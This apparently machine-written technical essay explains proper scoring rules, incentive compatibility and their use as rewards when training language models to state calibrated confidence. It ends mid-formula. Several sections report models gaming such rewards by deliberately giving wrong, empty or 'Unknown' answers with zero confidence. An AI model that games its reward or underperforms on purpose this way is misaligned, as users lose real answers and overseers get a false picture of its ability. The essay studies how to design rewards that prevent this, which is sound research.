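# Proper scoring rules and incentive-compatible mechanisms as rewards for learning systems

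## Incentive compatibility, proper scoring rules and what they assume

A proper scoring rule is a formula for grading a stated probability once the outcome is known, designed so that forecasters cannot expect a better grade by stating a probability other than the one they believe. The first ones were developed in meteorology in the 1950s to grade weather forecasts. Economists working on auctions and public spending developed a broader theory of the same kind, mechanism design, which studies rules that give people a reason to disclose what they privately know. Both bear on machine learning because a system that learns by trial and error tends toward whatever behavior earns reward. Its designer therefore has much the same problem as someone hiring a weather forecaster, which is to set rewards so that honesty earns the most. Since 2025 researchers have used proper scoring rules as rewards in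 training language models.

### Mechanisms and truthful reports

A mechanism is a rule, fixed in advance, that turns participants' reports into outcomes and payments. *Mechanism Design Theory* (2007), the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences' background paper to that year's economics prize, traces the idea to the economist Leonid Hurwicz, who in 1960 treated markets and other institutions as systems for exchanging messages. A participant's best response is the report with the highest expected payoff given what the others do. A mechanism is incentive compatible if reporting truthfully is a best response for each participant. It is strategyproof if no participant gains by misreporting, whatever the others report. Strategyproofness is the property to look for in a voting rule when voters may be strategic. Hurwicz's own 1972 definition of incentive compatibility required this stronger property.

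The standard example is the second-price auction, which William Vickrey proposed in 1961. Bids are secret, and the highest bidder wins but pays the second-highest bid. Suppose a bidder values a painting at $100 and the best rival bid is $80. Any bid above $80 wins the painting for $80, so bidding $100 or $150 gains the same $20, while bidding $70 loses the painting and gains nothing. If the best rival bid is $120 instead, an honest bid loses and the bidder pays nothing, while a winning bid would mean paying $120 for a painting they value at $100. The bidder's own bid affects whether they win but not the price they pay if they do, and they want to win exactly when that price is below $100. *Second-Price Sealed-Bid Auctions* (2025), a set of lecture notes from Brown University, states the result as a theorem: bidding one's value is a dominant strategy, meaning a best response to anything the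 others might do. Under the more familiar rule, where winners pay their own bids, an honest bid of $100 can't gain anything, so everyone bids below their value.

According to the revelation principle, any outcome that a mechanism produces in equilibrium (when everyone is playing a best response to everyone else) can also be produced by an incentive-compatible mechanism, in which people truthfully report their private information. A designer who insists on honesty therefore gives up none of the outcomes that could be reached by letting people shade and bluff. For example, suppose two bidders in a first-price auction have values that are independent and equally likely to lie anywhere from $0 to $100. In equilibrium, each bids half their value. Now suppose the auctioneer asks for their values instead and halves them to get the bids. Misreporting a value has the same effect as changing a bid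 in the original auction, so it can't increase a bidder's expected profit if the other bidder is honest.

Telling the truth is a best response here only if the other bidder is also truthful, which is a weaker guarantee than Vickrey's auction offers. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences also points out that the principle secures one good equilibrium, but the same mechanism may have worse ones, and the participants may end up in one of those.

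### Scoring a stated probability

A scoring rule is about the simplest mechanism there is, with one participant and one number to report. The forecaster states a probability q that some event will happen, and receives S(q, 1) if it happens and S(q, 0) if it does not. If the forecaster's actual belief is p, the expected score is

p · S(q, 1) + (1 − p) · S(q, 0).

A scoring rule is proper if, for every belief p, the honest report q = p maximizes the expected score under p. It is strictly proper if no other report does.

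A rule that is proper but not strictly proper doesn't always make honesty better than every alternative. Border's *Convexity and incentive design* notes that a rule that gives everyone the same score is proper, because honesty does no worse than anything else. Another example is the zero-one score, which gives 1 if the outcome the forecaster called more likely occurs and 0 otherwise. Someone who believes an event has a probability of 0.7 averages 0.7 under this rule whether they report 0.51, 0.7 or 1, so the honest report does no better than the other two.

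Three strictly proper rules recur throughout the literature. With x = 1 if the event happens and x = 0 if it does not, and with higher scores better, they are:

- Brier (or quadratic) score: −(x − q)²
- Log score: log q if the event happens, log(1 − q) if it does not
- Spherical score: q / √(q² + (1 − q)²) if the event happens, (1 − q) / √(q² + (1 − q)²) if it does not

Sign and scale conventions vary between authors. Waghmare and Ziegel (2025), in *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation*, treat scores as penalties to minimize and report that most recent work does the same. The version of the Brier score that sums over all possible outcomes is twice the one above when there are only two outcomes. These differences don't affect incentives. Multiplying a score by a positive constant, or adding an amount that depends only on the outcome, doesn't change the best report.

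According to Waghmare and Ziegel, Brier was the first to look for a score that a dishonest forecaster could not "play", in 1950. I. J. Good proposed the log score in 1952, and John McCarthy gave the modern definition of propriety in a 1956 paper. In a letter about that paper, McCarthy (1981) described paying a weatherman according to the probabilities he announced and the weather that followed. The first problem was to motivate the weatherman to give his actual probabilities, which "puts a certain requirement on the payoff rule".

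Suppose a forecaster believes that rain has probability 0.7. Under the Brier score, reporting 0.7 earns −(0.3)² = −0.09 if it rains and −(0.7)² = −0.49 if it does not, so the expected score is 0.7 × (−0.09) + 0.3 × (−0.49) = −0.21. Claiming that rain is certain earns 0 if it rains and −1 if it does not, so the expected score is −0.30. The honest report also beats every other report, because a forecaster who believes the probability is p and reports q has an expected score of −p(1 − p) − (p − q)². The report affects only the second term, which is highest, at zero, when q = p.

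The linear score, which looks like the most natural rule, rewards exaggeration. It equals the probability that the forecaster gave to what actually happened: q if it rains, 1 − q if it does not. For a forecaster who believes the chance of rain is 0.7, reporting that belief gives an expected score of 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.58, while claiming certainty gives 0.70. For any belief above one half, the expected score rises until q = 1, so a forecaster who wants to do well will report every mild opinion as a certainty. *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation* (Gneiting and Raftery, 2005), a technical report whose 2007 journal version became the standard reference, singles out the linear score as improper "despite its intuitive appeal".

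| Rule | Average for saying 0.7 | Average for saying 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Brier | −0.21 | −0.30 |
| Log (natural) | −0.61 | −∞ |
| Spherical | 0.76 | 0.70 |
| Linear | 0.58 | 0.70 |

*Expected scores for a forecaster whose belief is 0.7.*

The spherical score is the linear score divided by the length of the vector (q, 1 − q), and this division makes it strictly proper. Unlike the other scores, the log score has no lower bound. A forecaster who assigns probability 0 to an event that then happens receives a score of negative infinity, which is inconvenient when the score is used as a reward.

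### The convex curve behind every proper score

These formulas are not a lucky handful. Leonard Savage described the general form in 1971, and Gneiting and Raftery later proved it rigorously and for much more general kinds of outcome. For a yes-or-no event, and leaving aside some technicalities about infinite values, a scoring rule is proper exactly when there is a convex function G on the interval from 0 to 1 such that

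S(q, 1) = G(q) + (1 − q) · G′(q)  and  S(q, 0) = G(q) − q · G′(q),

where G′ is the slope of G (at a kink, any slope that keeps the line below the curve). The rule is strictly proper exactly when G is strictly convex, which means that its graph has no straight stretches.

Substituting the two formulas into the expected score gives G(q) + (p − q) · G′(q) for a forecaster who believes p and reports q. This is the height at p of the line tangent to the curve G at q. A convex curve never falls below its tangent lines, so no report has an expected score above G(p), and the honest report scores exactly G(p) in expectation. Misreporting lowers the expected score by the gap between the curve and the tangent line at p. This gap is (p − q)² for the Brier score and the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much two probability distributions differ, for the log score.

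The converse also holds, and *General Truthfulness Characterizations Via Convex Analysis* (Frongillo and Kash, 2012) explains why in a form that also covers auctions. For any fixed report, the expected score is a straight line as the belief varies. If honesty is always optimal, the honest forecaster's expected score at each belief is the highest of these lines, and the maximum of a set of straight lines is always convex. In the auction above, with a best rival bid of $80, an honest bidder with value v gains nothing when v is below $80 and v − 80 when it is above. This curve is also convex, with slope 0 where the bidder loses and 1 where the bidder wins. Roger Myerson had established the auction version in 1981. Researchers studying scoring rules and auctions had been proving nearly the same theorem for decades, mostly without reference to each other's work.

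G(p) is therefore the score an honest forecaster with belief p expects. For the Brier score it is −p(1 − p), which gives −0.25 at a belief of 0.5, −0.21 at 0.7, −0.09 at 0.9 and 0 at certainty. So an honest forecaster expects a higher score when their belief is near 0 or 1 than when it is near 0.5. The shape of G depends on the rule, and its minimum can be away from 0.5 if the rule is asymmetric, but no strictly proper rule can have a flat G.

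This is partly welcome, because it gives the forecaster a reason to learn more. Suppose a further measurement would move the belief of 0.7 to either 0.9 or 0.5, with equal chances. The expected Brier score after measuring is the average of −0.09 and −0.25, or −0.17, against −0.21 without measuring, so the forecaster should accept a deduction of up to 0.04 from its score to make the measurement. McCarthy wanted a similar incentive in 1956, one that would lead the weatherman to run the experiments his employer would have chosen. But a forecaster can also raise G(p) by finding an easier question, and the score does not distinguish this from learning more about the original one.

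### From a score to a reward

Reinforcement learning uses a score, called the reward, to change a learner's behavior. The learner is a policy, which for a language model is a probability distribution over its possible replies to a prompt. Training samples some outputs from the policy, computes a reward for each, and adjusts the model's parameters so that outputs with above-average rewards become more likely and the rest less likely. Over many rounds, this raises the expected reward of a sampled output, which is the training objective in *Beyond Binary Rewards* (Damani, Puri and colleagues, 2025). That paper uses Group Relative Policy Optimization, which computes the average reward over several outputs sampled for the same prompt. To train with a scoring rule, one has the model state its confidence alongside its answer, checks the answer, scores the confidence against the result, and includes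 that score in the reward.

Suppose the model gets 70% of a certain kind of question right and the Brier score is its only reward. On these questions, outputs that state a confidence of 1 average −0.30, those that state 0.9 average −0.25, and those that state 0.7 average −0.21, so the updates favor 0.7. This process does not require the model to hold a belief and decide to disclose it. The theory of scoring rules assumes a forecaster who knows p and works out the best report, whereas training, if it goes well, adjusts the model's reports until they match the observed frequencies. Training therefore rewards calibration, the agreement between stated confidence and how often the answers are right. Whether calibration counts as honesty here depends on whether the model has beliefs for its reports to match, which *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules* (Oesterheld,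 Treutlein and colleagues, 2023) explicitly assumes.

Language models were trained with a proper scoring rule long before this. Oesterheld and colleagues note that the loss used to train them to predict text is the log score with its sign reversed. But that score applies to the probabilities the network computes for the next piece of text. A confidence of "70%" written in an answer is itself text, and ordinary pretraining does nothing in particular to match it to how often the model is right.

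### What the guarantee assumes

The proof that honesty pays takes a few lines of algebra, and it relies on six conditions that the algebra does not mention.

Proper scoring rules assume that the report does not affect the outcome. The expected score holds p fixed while the forecaster varies q. If announcing q also shifts p, as a published forecast of a bank run might, the forecast is a performative prediction, and the best report balances accuracy against steering the event. McCarthy recognised this condition from the start. Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij (2025), in *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions*, quote his fourth assumption, that "neither the forecaster nor the [principal] can influence the predicted event", where the principal is whoever pays for the forecast. The assumption also needs care when a forecaster grades its own answers,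 because by choosing the answer it also chooses the event.

The recorded outcome must be the true one, because a proper score elicits the probability of whatever is recorded. If an evaluator gets one verdict in ten wrong, at random and in either direction, an answer with a 0.7 chance of being right has a 0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.1 = 0.66 chance of passing, so reporting 0.66 earns the highest expected score.

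Before giving a proper score to the learner, a designer can safely multiply it by a positive constant or add an amount that depends only on the outcome. Most other changes are not safe, including some that seem routine. For example, meteorologists often convert scores into "skill scores", which measure a forecaster's improvement over a reference forecast as a fraction of the greatest possible improvement. Gneiting and Raftery point out that skill scores are generally improper even when the underlying score is proper.

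The questions must also stay fixed. Under the Brier score, a forecaster that can swap a question on which its belief is 0.7 for one on which it is 0.95 raises its expected score from −0.21 to about −0.05 without forecasting any better. For the same reason, Gneiting and Raftery treat scores as directly comparable only when the forecasters faced exactly the same situations.

The agent must maximize its expected score, not something else that depends on the score. Carvalho (2015) observes in *Tailored proper scoring rules elicit decision weights* that proper scoring rules implicitly assume risk neutrality. Suppose a forecaster receives one dollar plus the Brier score in dollars, and values money by its square root, so each extra cent matters less than the last. With a belief of 0.7, this person does best by reporting about 0.65, which slightly lowers the average payment but reduces the loss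 if the event doesn't happen. Risk aversion should worry designers of machine rewards less than it worries experimental economists, because the usual training objective is already an average. A prize that goes only to the top scorer is more of a concern, because the agent then does best by maximizing its chance of finishing first, and an honest report need not do that.

Finally, training has to find the report that maximizes the expected score. Propriety doesn't guarantee that a learning process will reach this report, and the incentive to improve is weak close to it. Under the Brier score, a forecaster who says 0.75 when the right figure is 0.7 loses only 0.0025 per question on average, while the score for an honest forecast of 0.7 varies by 0.4 depending on whether the event happens. The choice of proper rule also matters when training falls short of the maximum. All proper rules rank the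 perfect forecaster first, but Waghmare and Ziegel note that they can rank imperfect forecasters differently, even with unlimited data.

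## Rewarding language models for an answer and a stated confidence

Reinforcement learning on questions with checkable answers usually gives a model a reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. An answer with probability p of being right then has an expected reward of p, whatever confidence the model states. A lucky guess gets the same reward as an answer the model would get right every time, and a wrong guess scores no lower than admitting ignorance. A model with a 5% chance of guessing a date correctly therefore does better on average by guessing, and claiming to be certain doesn't reduce its reward.

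A scoring rule on its own makes a bad reward for a model that also chooses the answer. If an event has probability p, an honest forecaster's expected Brier score is −p(1 − p), which is highest when p is 0 or 1. Weather forecasters can't bring the probability of rain to 0, but a model can bring the probability that its answer is correct to 0 on any question by writing nonsense, and can then state a confidence of 0. Damani and colleagues took a model already trained to answer HotpotQA, a set of factual questions that require combining facts from different paragraphs, and trained it further on the Brier score alone. Its accuracy was then zero. It had learned to give empty or trivial answers with a confidence of 0, which made it perfectly calibrated.

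### Adding the two rewards

Their solution is to pay for both. If q is the stated confidence, the combined reward is 1 − (1 − q)² for a right answer and −q² for a wrong one, which is the usual 1 or 0 plus the Brier score. One might worry that the model would sacrifice accuracy for calibration, but a line of algebra shows that it has no reason to. For an answer with probability p of being right, the expected reward is

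p − p(1 − q)² − (1 − p)q² = p² − (p − q)².

For any answer, the second term is best when q = p, so the model should state its confidence honestly. The expected reward is then p², which grows with p, so the model should also give the answer most likely to be right. Suppose it has two candidate answers, with 0.6 and 0.3 chances of being right. With honest confidence, the first earns 0.36 on average and the second 0.09. Claiming certainty for the first answer lowers its average reward to 0.20, and writing nonsense with a confidence of 0 earns exactly 0.

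The bonus λ for being right must be large enough that an honest forecaster's expected reward never falls as the probability p of being right rises. That reward is λp + G(p), where the convex curve G gives the forecaster's expected score, so the slope of G must never drop below −λ. Since G is convex, its slope is lowest at p = 0. For the Brier score the slope there is −1, so a bonus of 1 is just enough. For the log score it is −∞, so no finite bonus is enough. Damani and colleagues prove that a large enough bonus exists for any bounded proper scoring rule.

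### Results on factual questions and mathematics

Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B, an open model with 7 billion parameters, on 20,000 HotpotQA questions. They removed one or both of the relevant paragraphs from two thirds of the questions, so that the model would often have good reason to be unsure. The model reasoned, answered, discussed what might be wrong with its answer, and stated a confidence between 0 and 1. For comparison, they trained the same model on correctness alone and asked for its confidence afterwards. They measured calibration with expected calibration error (ECE), which sorts answers into ten groups by stated confidence and averages the gap between confidence and accuracy.

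| Training | HotpotQA accuracy | HotpotQA ECE | Accuracy on six other datasets | ECE on six other datasets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 39.7% | 0.53 | 53.3% | 0.40 |
| Correctness only | 63.0% | 0.37 | 53.9% | 0.46 |
| Correctness only, plus a separate classifier for confidence | 63.0% | 0.07 | 53.9% | 0.24 |
| Correctness plus Brier score | 62.1% | 0.03 | 56.2% | 0.21 |

The correctness-only model was right 63% of the time but nearly always stated a confidence close to 100%, so its expected calibration error (ECE) was 0.37. Adding the Brier score to the reward removed almost all of the calibration error and lowered accuracy by less than one percentage point.

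A model can have a low ECE, though, even if its stated confidence barely distinguishes right answers from wrong ones. A model that is right 62% of the time could state 62% on every question and have an ECE of 0, with an average Brier score of about −0.24. The trained model averaged −0.21 and the correctness-only model −0.37, so most of the improvement came from matching overall confidence to overall accuracy. AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher stated confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting half. The Brier term raised it from 0.50, which is chance level, to 0.69.

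On the six other datasets, correctness-only training worsened calibration, while the combined reward roughly halved the original calibration error to an ECE of 0.21, which is still large. Damani and colleagues also sampled several answers to the same question and added up the confidences of the distinct answers. On unfamiliar datasets the totals exceeded 1, although only one answer could be right.

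The combined reward lost its advantage over a separate classifier in mathematics. Damani and colleagues used 15,000 problems with numerical answers, which an automatic checker can grade almost without error. The combined reward gave an accuracy of 72.7% and an ECE of 0.10, compared with 72.9% and 0.26 for correctness alone. The classifier, a second 7-billion-parameter model that predicted whether the first one's answers were right, also reached an ECE of 0.10 and had a higher AUROC (0.78 against 0.67), but it requires training and running two large models. The benefit of the Brier term also varied between models. On HotpotQA, it cut ECE from 0.38 to 0.09 for OLMo-2-7B but only from 0.36 to 0.23 for Qwen3-8B.

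Most of the improvement in calibration came from the reward rather than from the written discussion of uncertainty. Prompting the model rewarded only for correctness to discuss uncertainty lowered its ECE on HotpotQA only from 0.37 to 0.34. The model trained with the Brier term had an ECE of 0.09 even without such discussion.

### Training the confidence alone

Another way to stop a model from giving up is to treat its answer as fixed and reward only the confidence it states afterwards, as Bani-Harouni, Pellegrini and colleagues (2025) do in *Rewarding Doubt*. Like a weather forecaster, the model then can't affect the outcome that decides its score, so a scoring rule is safe without any bonus. They use the log score, clipped so that a wrong answer stated with full confidence doesn't incur an infinite penalty.

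They trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct on TriviaQA, a set of general-knowledge questions, with confidence on a scale from 0 to 10. ECE fell from 0.35 to 0.02 and AUROC rose from 0.59 to 0.86, while accuracy stayed at 63%. A small classifier reading the model's internal activations had about the same ECE (0.02) but a lower AUROC (0.82). The improvement partly carried over to other subjects. On medical exam questions, ECE fell from 0.45 to 0.11. On commonsense questions, ECE didn't improve (0.28 before, 0.29 after), though AUROC rose from 0.54 to 0.64.

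This method can't improve the answers, so training for accuracy has to happen separately. Damani and colleagues tested a Brier version of it, starting from the HotpotQA model they had trained only for correctness. Accuracy stayed at 62.0% and ECE fell to 0.08, but AUROC was only 0.53, so the stated confidences barely separated right answers from wrong ones. They suspect that a model already trained for correctness is a poor starting point. Bani-Harouni and colleagues got better results on TriviaQA starting from a general-purpose assistant, which would fit that explanation, but the questions were also different.

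### When giving up pays more than trying

Weighting the Brier term heavily to improve calibration can give a model a reason to answer wrongly on purpose. With weight k, a model that tries to answer correctly and reports its true chance p of being right earns p − kp(1 − p) on average. At k = 2 this equals p(2p − 1), which is negative whenever p is below 0.5. A deliberately wrong answer with a confidence of 0 still earns 0, so the model does better not to try on any question it would probably get wrong. Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026) call this confidence reward hacking in *On the Effectiveness of Reward Functions in Reinforcement Learning for Confidence Calibration*. They use Brier-k and Log-k to name the reward that gives 1 for a correct answer plus k times the Brier or log score.

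| Chance of being right | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brier-1 | 0.04 | 0.16 | 0.36 | 0.64 |
| Brier-2 | −0.12 | −0.08 | 0.12 | 0.48 |
| Log-1 | −0.30 | −0.27 | −0.07 | 0.30 |
| Brier score alone | −0.16 | −0.24 | −0.24 | −0.16 |

*Average reward for an honest best effort. Giving up with a confidence of 0 earns 0 under all four rewards.*

Under Log-1, a real attempt has a higher expected reward than an answer that is certain to be wrong, given with a confidence of 0, only if the attempt's chance of being right exceeds about 0.65. Damani and colleagues tested how this affected a model's answers in a small prediction game. The model saw up to five draws from an unknown distribution over five options and had to predict the next draw, but it could also answer −1, which was never right, with a confidence of 0. Under Log-1, it did so almost every time, ending with an accuracy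 of 0% and perfect calibration. Under Brier-1, it predicted correctly 34% of the time, with an ECE of 0.02. When they trained on HotpotQA with Log-1, however, the model continued to attempt the questions and reached an accuracy of 59.5%, which left open whether the problem would arise on ordinary questions.

### Conditions for a safe reward

Tan and colleagues work out which rewards are immune. Let f(q) be the reward for a right answer with stated confidence q, and g(q) the reward for a wrong one. They require that honest confidence maximize the expected reward and that the honest reward never fall as p rises. (They also require that f never fall and g never rise as confidence increases, but show that this follows from the honesty requirement.) For smooth f and g, these requirements hold exactly when

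f′(q)/(q − 1) = g′(q)/q ≤ 0 for all q between 0 and 1, and f(0) ≥ g(0),

where f(0) and g(0) are the values the rewards approach as q falls to 0. The equation comes from honesty. The expected reward p · f(q) + (1 − p) · g(q) can peak at q = p only if its slope there, p · f′(p) + (1 − p) · g′(p), is zero. The inequality ensures that this point is a maximum, and if it is strict, honesty is the only best report.

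A reward rule rules out giving up if an answer stated with zero confidence gets at least as much when it is right as when it is wrong. Checking this at zero confidence is enough because the honest reward grows with p at the rate f(p) − g(p), which is smallest at p = 0, since f never falls and g never rises. Brier-k gives a zero-confidence answer 1 − k if it is right and 0 if it is wrong, so it meets the condition for k up to 1. Log-k fails for every positive k, because its penalty for a right answer grows without limit as the stated confidence approaches 0.

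Unlike the theorem of Damani and colleagues, this one also covers rewards in which the bonus for being right depends on the stated confidence. An example is the Brier-log hybrid, which pays q for a right answer and q + log(1 − q) for a wrong one. (The same family of rewards results from averaging over quizzes with different thresholds for abstaining.)

### Which questions models give up on

Tan and colleagues tested whether hacking happens in practice by training Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct with each reward and comparing accuracy by difficulty. They switched off a normalization step in the training algorithm that can itself distort confidence. They used DeepMath, a collection of difficult mathematics problems, and their own version of HotpotQA, in which easy questions came with both relevant paragraphs, medium ones with one and hard ones with neither.

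| Reward | HotpotQA easy | HotpotQA medium | HotpotQA hard | DeepMath easy | DeepMath medium | DeepMath hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness only | 62.7% | 42.5% | 21.0% | 53.1% | 39.4% | 41.9% |
| Brier-1 | 63.2% | 41.8% | 20.3% | 51.1% | 38.0% | 39.8% |
| Brier-2 | 53.0% | 23.2% | 9.6% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Log-1 | 20.2% | 6.2% | 2.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Brier score alone | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
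| Log score alone | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

On HotpotQA, the model trained with Brier-2 lost about a sixth of its correct answers on easy questions and more than half on hard ones, as one would expect if it was choosing which questions to give up on. By the end of training, models trained with hackable rewards sometimes answered "Unknown" with a confidence of 0. Accuracy with Brier-1 stayed within about two points of correctness-only training on every dataset and at every difficulty.

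The theory is less good at predicting how far the damage spreads. Under Brier-2, trying a problem has a higher expected reward than giving up only when the chance of success is above 0.5. The correctness-only model got 53% of the easy DeepMath problems right, so a model that maximized its reward would have kept answering at least some of them, but the Brier-2 model gave up on them all. On the hardest third of BigMath, another mathematics collection, correctness-only training reached just 32%, so giving up should often have earned more reward, but the Brier-2 model also scored 32%. On the original HotpotQA, where no relevant paragraph is missing, Brier-2 and Log-1 each lowered accuracy by about a point at most. Tan and colleagues do not settle what determines whether a model learns the trick during training.

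Passing the test also doesn't guarantee that a reward trains well. The Brier-log hybrid is immune to hacking in theory, but the model trained with it reached only 33% on the easy DeepMath problems, twenty percentage points below correctness-only training. One possible reason is that the hybrid gives so little reward for attempting problems the model is likely to get wrong. An answer with a 0.4 chance of being right and an honestly stated confidence receives an average reward of about 0.09, compared with 0.16 under Brier-1 and 0.40 under correctness alone.

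### A floor under the stated confidence

The log score becomes safe if the model can't state a confidence close to 0. Tan and colleagues reduced its weight to 1/ln 202, or about 0.19. At this weight, the honest reward rises with p except when p is below 1/203. The model stated its confidence as a whole number from 0 to 100, and the scoring treated a 0 as 1/202, so no confidence could be scored as less than 1/203. Clipping the stated confidence has the same effect. In Tan and colleagues' experiments, accuracy closely matched that of correctness-only training at every difficulty on both HotpotQA and DeepMath.

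The low weight matters as much as the floor. For Log-1, the floor would have to be about 0.27, so the model could not distinguish an answer with a 20% chance of being right from a hopeless one. But a low weight also weakens the incentive to be calibrated. On the hardest third of BigMath, the model trained with the reduced log term stated confidences that averaged 30 percentage points above its accuracy, compared with 14 points under Brier-2.

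### Leaning toward over- or underconfidence

Strictly non-hackable rewards all have the same optimal report, but they differ in how much a model loses by deviating from it. Under Brier-1, a model whose answer has a 0.7 chance of being right loses 0.04 on average by stating either 0.9 or 0.5 instead of 0.7. Under the Brier-log hybrid, it loses 0.13 by stating 0.9 but only 0.05 by stating 0.5, so a model that is unsure of its chances does better to err on the low side. Tan and colleagues also constructed rewards that penalize underconfidence more. Under one of these, Overconfidence-4, the loss is 0.018 for stating 0.9 and 0.024 for stating 0.5. Overconfidence rewards with larger numbers in their names are closer to the correctness-only reward, under which a model loses nothing by misstating its confidence.

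These tilts appeared in training, but mostly at the overconfident end. On BigMath, average confidence exceeded accuracy by 32 percentage points under correctness-only training and by 18 points under Overconfidence-1000. With the other six rewards in the range, the two were within five points. Only Underconfidence-4 produced a clearly underconfident model, by four points. The hybrid should encourage underconfidence most strongly, but its model's average confidence nearly matched its accuracy. The overall trend was similar on other datasets and models, except in one run with many badly formatted outputs.

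### Several answers with a probability each

A confidence of 0.4 in one answer doesn't show how the other 0.6 is divided among the alternatives. In *Reaching Beyond the Mode*, Puri, Damani and colleagues (2026) ask a model for several different answers, each with its own confidence. The reward is the number of right answers plus the average Brier score over the list. They trained Qwen3-8B to list three diagnoses for patients whose symptoms fit several conditions. The lists contained an average of 0.77 correct diagnoses, against 0.65 for three separate attempts by a model trained to give one answer. However, the first diagnosis on the list was right less often (43% against 55%), though its confidence was well calibrated, with an ECE of 0.01.

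Calibration was much worse on HotpotQA questions with paragraphs missing, where the first answer had an ECE of 0.31, compared with 0.13 for the single-answer model. None of the three answers was right on more than 70% of these questions, so calibrated confidences would usually have added up to much less than 1, but the model's still added up to 1. Puri and colleagues attribute this to a tendency from before training that persisted because the model explored too little, even though the reward favored lower totals.

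If the possible answers are known in advance, the model doesn't need to choose one. *SanSi* (Gan, Lee and Kang, 2026) trains a model to assign a probability to every option on a given list, with a supervised loss that combines the log and Brier scores. The model can't score well by giving an answer it knows is wrong and reporting low confidence in it, because the correct option is always on the list.

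## Clipping, thresholding and normalizing the score

Designers often adjust a score before a learner receives it. They put a floor under the log score to avoid rewards of negative infinity, turn the score into a pass or fail, or use a training algorithm that rescales it. Any of these changes can make the best report differ from the forecaster's belief.

### Changes that keep a score proper

The two safe changes are multiplying the score by a positive constant and adding an amount that depends only on the outcome. They rescale and shift the expected scores of all reports equally. The multiplier can differ between questions, as long as it doesn't depend on the report or the outcome. Gneiting and Raftery note that the sum of two proper scores is also proper. Honest reporting maximizes each expected score and therefore their sum, which is why Gan and colleagues could safely add the log and Brier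 scores.

Most other changes break the slope condition for honesty, which Tan and colleagues built into their test for a safe reward. Jolliffe and Stephenson (2008), in *Proper Scores for Probability Forecasts Can Never Be Equitable*, write the condition as a ratio. At q = p, the slope of S(q, 0) divided by the slope of S(q, 1) must equal −p/(1 − p). Applying a curved function h to the score multiplies each slope by h's slope at that score. The two scores usually differ, so the multipliers usually differ too, and the ratio changes.

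Some curves turn one proper scoring rule into another. For example, if s is the Brier score for a yes-or-no event, then log(1 − √(−s)) is the log score. A curve that wasn't chosen to keep the score proper is unlikely to do so.

Weighting the score by the outcome is also unsafe. Suppose an employer who cares more about rainy days counts them double. The forecaster's expected score is then 2p · S(q, 1) + (1 − p) · S(q, 0). Apart from a constant factor, this is the expected score of someone who believes that the chance of rain is 2p/(1 + p). A forecaster who believes the chance is 0.7 therefore does best by reporting 0.82. *Properization* (Brehmer and Gneiting, 2018) gives the general rule that the best report is the belief in each outcome multiplied by that outcome's weight, with the results rescaled to add up to 1.

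They also describe a repair that works for many improper scores. The designer asks for the forecaster's belief, works out which report would be best for that belief under the improper rule, and scores that report instead. The employer would treat a stated 0.7 as 0.82, so the forecaster has no reason to exaggerate. This is the revelation principle applied to a single participant. The repair fails when no best report exists. For example, one meteorological score for quantities such as temperature equals the probability that the forecast placed within a fixed distance of the observed value. If the forecaster's belief is bell-shaped, concentrating the forecast more tightly around the peak keeps raising the expected score, so no smooth forecast is the best.

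### A floor under the reward or under the report

Suppose a designer replaces any log score below ln(0.1), about −2.30, with ln(0.1). A forecaster who believes an event has probability 0.8 and reports 0.8 has an expected score of 0.8 × ln(0.8) + 0.2 × ln(0.2), or about −0.50. The floor doesn't change this, since both log scores are above it. Reporting 1 instead earns 0 if the event happens and −2.30 if it doesn't, for an expected score of about −0.46. The exaggerated report scores better because the floor limits the penalty for being certain and wrong to 2.30, when it would otherwise be infinite.

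A floor of ln(0.1) can change the scores only of reports above 0.9 or below 0.1, but with that floor a forecaster does best to claim certainty for any belief above about 0.76 or below about 0.24. A lower floor distorts fewer reports. In their paper on *AlphaBet*, a system for training language models to forecast events, Ye, Zhang and colleagues (2026) prove that the log score is improper even with a floor of ln(0.001), though that floor affects only beliefs within about 0.003 of certainty. Their main experiments use the Brier score, which is bounded and needs no floor.

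Clipping the report avoids the problem. The designer lowers reports above 0.9 to 0.9, raises reports below 0.1 to 0.1, and then applies the ordinary log score. The worst possible score is again ln(0.1), but a fully certain report now scores only ln(0.9) when it is right.

| Treatment of the log score | Average for saying 0.8 | Average for saying 1 |
|---|---|---|
| None | −0.50 | −∞ |
| Reward floored at ln(0.1) | −0.50 | −0.46 |
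| Report clipped to between 0.1 and 0.9 | −0.50 | −0.54 |

*Expected scores for a forecaster whose belief is 0.8.*

Under the clipped version, a forecaster with a belief of 0.95 gets the same score for reporting 0.9, 0.95 or 1. The rule is therefore no longer strictly proper, but it is still proper, because no report has a higher expected score than the honest one. Bani-Harouni and colleagues clipped the confidence this way, rather than the reward.

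### Passing or failing a forecast

A threshold discards more information than a floor. Suppose a forecaster receives 1 if the squared error is at most 0.1 and 0 otherwise, so the report must be within about 0.316 of the outcome. A forecaster who believes the event has a 0.6 probability never passes by reporting 0.6, because the squared error is 0.16 if the event happens and 0.36 if it does not. Reporting 0.7 gives a squared error of 0.09 if the event happens, so the forecaster expects to pass 60% of the time.

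Every report from about 0.684 to 1 passes in the same cases. Forecasters with beliefs of 0.51 and 0.99 can therefore give the same report without reducing their chance of passing, and the designer learns only which outcome each considers more likely. Applying Brehmer and Gneiting's repair to this rule produces the zero-one score, which is proper but has the same limitation.

Loosening the threshold creates the opposite distortion. If a squared error of up to 0.3 passes, any report between about 0.46 and 0.54 passes whether or not it rains. A forecaster who is 90% sure of rain does best by reporting 0.5, which always scores 1, while the honest report of 0.9 fails one time in ten.

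### Dividing by the spread of a group

Even when the designer leaves the score alone, the training algorithm may change it. Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which Damani and colleagues used, compares each output's reward r with the rewards of all G outputs in its group. The result is the output's advantage, which sets how strongly training encourages or discourages it:

A = (r − mean) / (standard deviation + ε),

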